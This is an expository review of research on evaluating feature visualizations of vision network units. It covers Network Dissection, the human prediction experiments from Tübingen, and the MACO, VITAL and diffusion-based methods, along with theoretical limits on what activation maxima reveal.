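The argument against judging pictures by plausibility is that a readable picture may be false without showing any sign of it. If a unit responds only to lampshades and a generator adds a base, the picture looks like a convincing lamp. An unreadable picture at least doesn't give anyone a wrong idea of the unit. Plausibility may therefore be necessary for a useful picture, but it isn't evidence that the picture is accurate.

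A numerical score for plausibility has the same weakness. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) scored pictures of class units by how closely they resembled real images of the class. It left out methods that use generators, because a generator makes its pictures resemble photographs and would score well whatever the unit detects.

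A picture of what a unit detects can be judged on four separate properties. It is recognizable if people can name what it shows, and natural-looking if it could pass for a photograph. It is faithful if what it shows is what excites the unit, and useful for prediction if it helps people tell how the unit will respond to other images.

An image can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. Oxford's class images contained recognizable dog faces but did not look natural. The lamp with an added base is recognizable but not faithful. In the monkey experiments, one generator produced a natural-looking bird for neurons that probably respond to a curved edge, so that picture was not faithful. Google's picture of something like the top of a dog's head was recognizable, but it would not have helped anyone predict that the channel also responds to a spoon with a fur-like texture. A photograph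 of a bird on a branch is natural, but it doesn't help people predict how the unit would respond to the branch without the bird. A high-frequency pattern can be faithful without helping people predict how the unit responds to photographs.

Usefulness for prediction is the easiest of the four to measure with people, because their answers are either right or wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

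P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If people are right 60% of the time without a picture and 67% with one, the picture is worth 7 percentage points.

### Scoring units against a list of concepts

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used a method called Network Dissection to compare single channels with random mixtures. It measures how interpretable a channel is without showing anyone a synthetic image, by checking whether the channel's strongest responses overlap with any of 1,197 outlined concepts.

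The standard for a match is lenient. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 100 pixels, and the two areas share 8, the overlap is 8 out of a combined 192 pixels, or 4.2%. That is just enough for the channel to count as a detector. The threshold is low partly because the marked area is usually much smaller than an object.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels with people. Raters saw 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only channels for which raters had already accepted a label written by a person. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of the 256 channels qualified. For these channels, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, acceptance was 37% for automatic labels and 82%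 for human ones. The automatic labels did worse there because the list of concepts has few terms for simple patterns.

The list limits the method in higher layers too, because a channel that detects something not on the list scores badly even if its meaning is clear. A label may also be one of several reasonable descriptions. For example, a person labeled one channel "horizontal lines", while the program labeled it "crosswalk".

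ResNet detected the largest number of different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks therefore seemed more interpretable, but later experiments with people did not support this as a general trend.

### Which photograph excites the channel?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. The Tübingen group tested the pictures Google had introduced in 2017, on channels of GoogLeNet, the network Google had used.

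In the basic task, a participant saw two new photographs, one that produced a high activation in a channel and one that produced a low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. As a guide, the screen showed nine images with very high activations on one side and nine with very low activations on the other. These reference images were either synthetic or photographs, and some trials of the first experiment had none. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

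Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, covered 80 channels, and varied the number of reference images. The table also includes a later experiment, described below, which used a different task.

| Task | Participants | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
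| Pick the photograph that excites the channel, with nine high and nine low references | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same | 23 | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same, with one high reference | 23 | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Pick the covered photograph that excites the channel more | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images clearly helped participants, raising accuracy by about 30 points in the first experiment, but photographs, which the group had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. The size of the accuracy gap between the two is less certain than its direction, since it was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second with the same arrangement of references.

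Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few called them exhausting to understand. The researchers were often surprised that people found the right answer.

Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but a second problem remains. If a channel responds to branches and most photographs of branches include a bird, someone who wrongly thinks it detects birds will still usually choose correctly. People can therefore do well by knowing what tends to accompany a high activation, whereas the main argument for synthetic images is that they show what causes it.

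### Predicting the effect of a change

For the group's next experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how that response changes when part of an image is covered.

The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a channel and made two copies of each, covering a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. A computer had tried every position for the square and selected the two that left the channel's activation highest and lowest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If a channel detects dogs' heads, for example, that would be the copy in which the head is still visible.

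Online participants, in five groups of 50, each answered 18 main questions. One group saw no reference images. The others saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, or nine photographs blurred outside the most important area.

Without references, people were right 60% of the time. With synthetic images they were right 67% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract), and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Only the difference between having references and having none was statistically significant.

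Synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without considering the channel, gave 63% accuracy.

This result weakens the case for synthetic images more than the first one did, because the task was designed around their supposed strength. However, the blurred photographs marked the important area and did not help more either, so the difficulty may lie partly in the task or the channels. Accuracy was close to chance for many channels and high for a few, and it tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. A large square is also crude, since it may cover several features at once.

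### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the first task again in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether larger or newer networks are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units, so one unit may not have to represent several things, and because networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

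The study compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network and type of reference image, at least 63 online participants answered 40 questions each, covering 84 randomly chosen units. More than 1,900 people took part in all, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. (The researchers did not test synthetic images for vision transformers, because they found no generally accepted way to make them.)

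An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave significantly better results with synthetic images than an ordinary one, which agrees with the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks produce clearer pictures. Photographs were still far more helpful than the synthetic images.

Google had chosen its settings for GoogLeNet, and they might not suit other networks. The researchers therefore used a program to find, for each unit, the strongest diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This means weak activation cannot explain why the synthetic images were less helpful. But a strong diversity term can add unrelated details, as Olah and colleagues had noted in 2017, and this may have made the images harder to interpret.

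In the standard task, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing a less extreme photograph for the high end, one that still excited the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. They kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when those references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People could recognize what excited a unit most but could say little about its weaker responses, which are far more common.

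People who felt sure were usually right more often with photographs, but this was true for two networks at most with synthetic images.

### A loophole in the task, and a test from 2026

In these experiments, people can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If the images with very low activations all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right choice.

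Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the high-activation photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should have had to guess, but 62 participants were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50, and 46 participants were right 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer.

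The loophole therefore helps more with some networks than with others. In the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer does better, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50, so small differences between networks in the earlier results are not reliable. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is more reliable, because it also appeared when Borowski and colleagues showed a single high-activation image and no low ones, which left nothing to rule out.

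Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested features that sparse autoencoders had learned from six vision transformers, rather than single units, and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs.

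In the first task, participants clicked on the point in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how the activity at that point ranks within the photograph. A point with the photograph's average activity scores 50, and the most active point scores 100. If the average is at the 60th percentile, a click at the 80th is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 75.

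In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program measured how well each description matched the photographs and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
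| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four networks trained without class labels were all harder to interpret than ViT-B, a network of similar size trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so their confidence was a poor guide to which network was easiest to interpret.

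Features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. The experiment did not find that networks were easier to interpret if they classified images more accurately, although six networks are too few to rule out a connection. Every participant saw all three kinds of explanation together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic images contributed.

### Tests of newer pictures

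The experiments in Tübingen tested one method for making synthetic images, and another might do better. Fel and colleagues found that Google's 2017 method, when applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have. Their method, MACO, also describes an image as a sum of waves, but it fixes each wave's strength at the average for photographs. The search can change only the waves' phases, meaning their positions.

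*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO with 174 online participants, who had to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. The test also included Google's 2017 pictures and a group that saw no pictures. Both the type of picture and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replaced activation maximization with a search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a hidden unit, they used the photographs that excite it most. They report that people found the resulting images easier to understand than earlier synthetic ones.

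A method that copies the statistics of top-activating photographs can also copy irrelevant details, such as the grass behind a bird when the unit responds to the beak. Görgün and colleagues therefore give more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. Ratings of how understandable a picture is cannot show whether this removes enough of the background, because they don't measure how faithfully the picture represents what the unit detects.

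Other researchers want measures that need fewer people. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with the 2023 task would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures, such as one for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and describes user studies that compare these measures with people's judgements.

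### Replies from users of feature visualization

The experiments give little support to the defense that feature visualization is a tool for experts. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other people, and both groups did better with photographs. In the 2021 experiment, the two lead researchers answered the questions themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. However, neither experiment tested people who had spent months studying a few units, as OpenAI's researchers had with the curve detectors.

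Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen units with channels picked for being interpretable, mostly from Google's selection. Accuracy was slightly higher for the selected channels, but the difference was not significant, and photographs remained more helpful. This weakens another possible objection, that randomly chosen units are a poor test because many have no clear meaning.

Olah and colleagues had recommended using synthetic images together with photographs. The 2021 experiment tested this with a mixed group, which did no better than the others. However, the mixed group saw the same total number of images, so it saw fewer of each kind than a group shown only that kind.

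Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also tested a combination, this time of different kinds of synthetic image. They planted 12 faults in networks, each causing a particular visual feature to trigger a wrong label, and asked 1,000 people to pick out the triggers from eight options. Nine groups of 100 each saw images from a different method, and a tenth group saw images from all nine. The combination did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, while guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

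That experiment is also relevant to the reply that pictures are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Pictures of hidden units helped people find the faults less than pictures of the class unit did, and pictures made with Google's wave-based method did not convincingly help. Some pictures of class units made with a different image description were among the most helpful. Casper and colleagues caution that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

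The participants had to choose from a list of possible triggers, but a researcher has to think of the possibilities first. Synthetic images have sometimes helped with that. Google's researchers, for example, got the idea for the baseball patch from them. Such successes show that a picture can lead to a good hypothesis, but not how often this happens, or whether the same researchers would have had the idea after looking at photographs for as long.

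## Whether networks process synthetic images as they process photographs

Networks may process synthetic images differently from photographs, which could explain why synthetic images help people less. A unit can often reach a high activation in more than one way. Suppose a "cat" unit adds up the activations of a unit for ears and a unit for fine stripes. A photograph of a cat activates the ear unit at 8 and the stripe unit at 0, while a synthetic image activates them at 0 and 20. The synthetic image excites the cat unit more, but through a connection that photographs of cats never use. It correctly shows what excites the unit most but reveals almost nothing about how the network recognizes cats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* calls such images "neural illusions".

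In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network processes synthetic images as it processes photographs. They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead people while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The researchers studied class units in GoogLeNet because it is clear what each should detect. They chose ten classes at random and generated ten images for each with Google's 2017 method. They then ran these images and ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. To compare two images, they ranked a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and calculated how well the rankings agreed. This measure, the Spearman correlation, is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they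 are unrelated.

A score of 1 equals the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and a score of 0 equals the average between two photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of airplanes, 0.20 between photographs of an airplane and a cat, and 0.22 between a photograph of an airplane and a synthetic airplane. The synthetic image then scores (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

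The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To test whether any unfamiliar image would score this low, the group calculated new baselines from two other collections, one of newer photographs of the ImageNet classes and one of photographs of objects outside those classes. Two photographs of the same kind of object from either collection were still much more alike than a synthetic image and a photograph, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although synthetic images may be far more unfamiliar than any photograph.

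The test by Geirhos and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Two images that score 0 may still excite some of the same units, because photographs of different classes also share some processing. The test compares whole layers, including units that respond to the background and have no effect on the class. If a unit responds to the branch in a photograph of a perched bird, and not to the bird, a good synthetic image for that unit should leave out the bird, which would lower its score. The group also tested only one network and one way of making the synthetic images.

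Some synthetic images have also led to correct predictions about photographs, as with the baseball that made a network classify a whale as a shark. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite the low scores as a reason to doubt synthetic images, but their own synthetic images of "car" revealed a reliance on roads that a separate test supported. The scores are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that someone who sees a texture or an object part in a synthetic image cannot assume that the network's lower and middle layers respond to the same thing in photographs.

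### What a maximum can reveal

Even an image that the network processes normally shows only the top of a unit's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues worked out mathematically how much this reveals about the rest of the range. They assumed that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that the user knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, which is more than a real search provides. The user must then predict the unit's activation for other images.

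Someone who knows nothing else can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem says that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any unit and any method, there is another function with the same two extreme images and the same two extreme activations for which the method is wrong, on some image, by at least

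(max − min) / 2.

This holds even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, or that it never falls as the pixel values rise.

For example, take an image with a single pixel *x*, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and two possible units:

f(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5)

g(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5)

Both give 0 for black and 1 for white, and both rise all the way from one to the other. Activation maximization returns a white pixel in either case. But for mid-grey, where *x* is 0.5, f gives 0.01 and g gives 0.99. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.49 for both, and any other guess is further off for one of them. The user cannot even tell whether grey is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum, which is the group's second theorem. (The proof uses a similar pair with flat stretches, for which the difference at mid-grey is the whole range.)

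Knowing more about the function can narrow the possible activations between the two ends. If the user knows that the function is a straight line, mid-grey must give 0.5. Knowing only that the activation never changes by more than 1.2 times the change in the pixel still limits the value at mid-grey to between 0.4 and 0.6. Adversarial training tends to limit how sharply a network's outputs can change, which may partly explain why people find synthetic images from networks trained this way more helpful.

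With more than one pixel, a user may be unable to predict even a weighted sum's response to other images from the images that activate it most and least. A unit with weights 3 and 4 and a unit with weights 6 and 1 both give 7 for two white pixels and 0 for two black ones, but if only the first pixel is white, they give 3 and 6. The Montreal group's fixed norm avoids this problem because the image that most activates a unit is then a scaled copy of its weights. Geirhos and colleagues likewise suggest that a regularizer could make weighted sums predictable.

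The theorems describe worst cases, and the group leaves open how often trained units behave as differently as f and g. People in the Tübingen experiments predicted activations from synthetic images better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out guaranteed predictions but allow guesses that happen to be right for the units training produces. The same limits apply to top-activating photographs, which also show only the upper end of a unit's activation range.

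The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their pictures. The group checked this on 84 GoogLeNet units that people had already been tested on. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search were somewhat easier for people to understand (rank correlation −0.36). But a second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had no relation to people's accuracy.

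### Fixing the strength of each wave

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the layer-by-layer test on it. Several recent methods try to keep synthetic images closer to photographs, but their inventors mostly measure success in other ways.

The excess of fine detail that led Fel and colleagues to develop MACO had not appeared in their pictures of older networks such as VGG. MACO keeps the waves' strengths *r* at their average over ImageNet photographs and looks for the phases

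φ* = arg max E[a(T(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))))],

where F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels, T is a random change to the image, *a* is the unit's activation, and E is the average over the random changes. Suppose the average strength is 3 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one. Google's 2017 method makes the broad wave grow faster, but after enough steps the fine one can still dominate. MACO can slide either wave sideways, but their strengths always stay at 3 to 1. Fel and colleagues chose to free the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. They needed only two kinds of random change, added noise and cropping, where Google had used about a dozen for some networks.

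*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO because, it says, the method keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. MACO's constraint does not guarantee this, because an image with the same frequency strengths but random phases looks something like a picture of clouds. The constraint can also be too strict. For example, a unit that responds to finely woven cloth may need more fine detail than the average photograph contains, and MACO cannot supply it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

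MACO did better than Google's method on three scores in a test on 500 class units in each of three networks. The first score is the distance between a picture and photographs of its class, measured in the network's own activations. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. The third is the share of pictures to which other classifiers give the intended label. For a ResNet, MACO lowered the first score from 1,837 to 1,248, but the FID only from 318 to 313. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of the ResNet pictures made with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with Google's method.

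These scores did not track the unit's activation. When Fel and colleagues left out the cropping and the noise, the pictures' class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but their FID worsened from 208 to 325, meaning that a network's responses to them were less like its responses to photographs.

Their test with online participants is more informative, because participants had to make predictions. MACO pictures helped people significantly more than Google's pictures, which did not help significantly more than having no pictures. But the test covered only class units, and no group saw photographs as a guide.

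### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches the distribution of a synthetic image's activations to that of reference photographs. The references are usually 50 random photographs of the class for a class unit, or the 50 image patches that most activate a hidden unit.

To compare distributions, the computer sorts each channel's activations by size. Suppose a channel has the activations 0, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions in a photograph, which become 0, 0, 1 and 5 when sorted. If a synthetic image repeats the channel's pattern everywhere and gives 4, 4, 4 and 4, the average squared difference between the sorted lists is (16 + 16 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 10.5. An image that gives 5, 0, 0 and 1 has a difference of zero, because sorting discards position. The method penalizes repetition unless the photographs have it too.

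Görgün and colleagues use weighting by contribution for hidden units but left it out of their main class pictures. When they included it for a class of mushroom, the picture showed little besides the cap and its colouring. They describe the choice as a trade-off between pictures that people can interpret and faithfulness to what the network uses. Their scores for class units therefore come from the unweighted pictures, which by their account are less faithful.

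The table gives the main results for class units in a ResNet-50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of photographs' activations.

| Pictures | Intended label from the ResNet-50 itself | Intended label from CLIP | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
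| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The low figures for MACO are surprising, given how well other classifiers had recognized MACO pictures in the earlier comparison. The settings explain at least part of the difference. When Görgün and colleagues made the MACO pictures 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, the ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 2.1% of them, although the researchers found the larger pictures easier to read. Because the scores are so sensitive to the settings, they are a poor basis for ranking methods.

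Görgün and colleagues note that the FID is close to what their method, VITAL, optimizes. CLIP's label is more independent, but it measures how typical of its class a picture looks. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures slightly more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%), but this doesn't show that the pictures describe the network more accurately.

In one experiment, the researchers mixed photographs from other classes into the reference set. With 20 of them, CLIP gave the intended label to only 47.3% of the pictures, but the ResNet-50 still gave it to 99.9%. The added photographs had changed what the pictures showed, but the ResNet-50's labels did not reflect this change.

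For hidden units, the group compared the activations from each method's pictures with those from the 50 photographs that most activate each unit. When a picture is randomly paired with one of these photographs, the picture activates the unit more strongly about 56% of the time for VITAL, 26% for MACO and 31% for Google's method. But Zimmermann and others had already found settings with which Google's method produced pictures that activated units at least as strongly as the best photographs, so the older methods' low figures may again reflect the settings.

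Forty-two people, tested on nine hidden units, correctly predicted the effect of covering part of an image 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Google's method. The test left out the most relevant comparison, the top-activating photographs, whose statistics VITAL copies. It therefore doesn't show whether people can learn anything from VITAL's pictures that they couldn't learn from the photographs.

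### Steering a diffusion model

The newest methods use diffusion models, which produce an image from pure noise by removing a little of the noise at each step. They are a stronger prior than the generators of 2016, and bring back the same doubt about which parts of a picture come from the unit. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the model Stable Diffusion draw an image that excites the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that this can find only images a prompt can describe, whereas many features have no name. (*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) turns the relationship around and visualizes features inside a diffusion model.)

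Zhou and colleagues steer the diffusion model directly, in a method called EnergyDPS:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the finished image.
3. Run that estimate through the network under study, and calculate how changes to the noisy image would alter the feature's activation.
4. Remove a little noise, and also move the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
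5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The aim is to sample each image in proportion to its probability among natural images times exp(β · *s*(**x**)), where *s*(**x**) is the feature's activation. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 1 and 10% give 3. The images that give 3 make up 45% of the samples with β = 1 and 86% with β = 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images. They contrast it with a strict activation cutoff, which favours images that barely pass.

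They tested the method on 100 random features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had learned from a DINOv3 network. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, so that none could produce more natural pictures simply by activating the feature less. The average activation was 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which also works through prompts. An automatic score for image quality was 0.58 for EnergyDPS, 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. Four people, who did not know which method had made which pictures, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures expressed a common idea. Their average ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

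Raters also described that common idea, and their descriptions agreed most for EnergyDPS. But raters can agree on a wrong description, and these features have no known meaning to check it against. The researchers could have tested the descriptions by using them to predict which new photographs excite each feature.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered the diffusion model towards a feature and a fixed text prompt at the same time. As they strengthened the prompt's influence, the images changed to show quite different things, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into a visualization. It also means that quite different images can excite a feature about equally, so something other than the feature must determine which image appears. The diffusion model does this when EnergyDPS runs without a prompt.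 The researchers accept that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network.

### A cow for a unit that detects grass

Geirhos and colleagues describe a misleading synthetic image that would pass their own test. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass, but its synthetic image shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this image much as it processes photographs of cows. The image would also do well on most of the newer scores, because it would resemble photographs, CLIP would recognize the cow, raters would agree on what they saw, and the unit's activation would be high.

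The FID, the labels from other classifiers and the ratings of clarity therefore mostly measure plausibility, even when a computer calculates them. The layer-by-layer test also favors pictures that resemble photographs. It would be especially weak evidence for VITAL, which adjusts the picture to match photographs' activations in several layers. Tests in which people predict activations come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they would reveal the error in the cow example only if they included images with cows or grass but not both.

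Editing the picture is a more direct check. If erasing the cow leaves the activation unchanged, the cow came from the prior or the reference photographs. Fel and colleagues did something similar with a mask that fades the parts of a picture that were least important in the search. The class score was 5.12 with the mask and 5.05 without it, so the faded parts had little effect on the score. Fading the remaining parts one at a time would show which of them the unit responds to.
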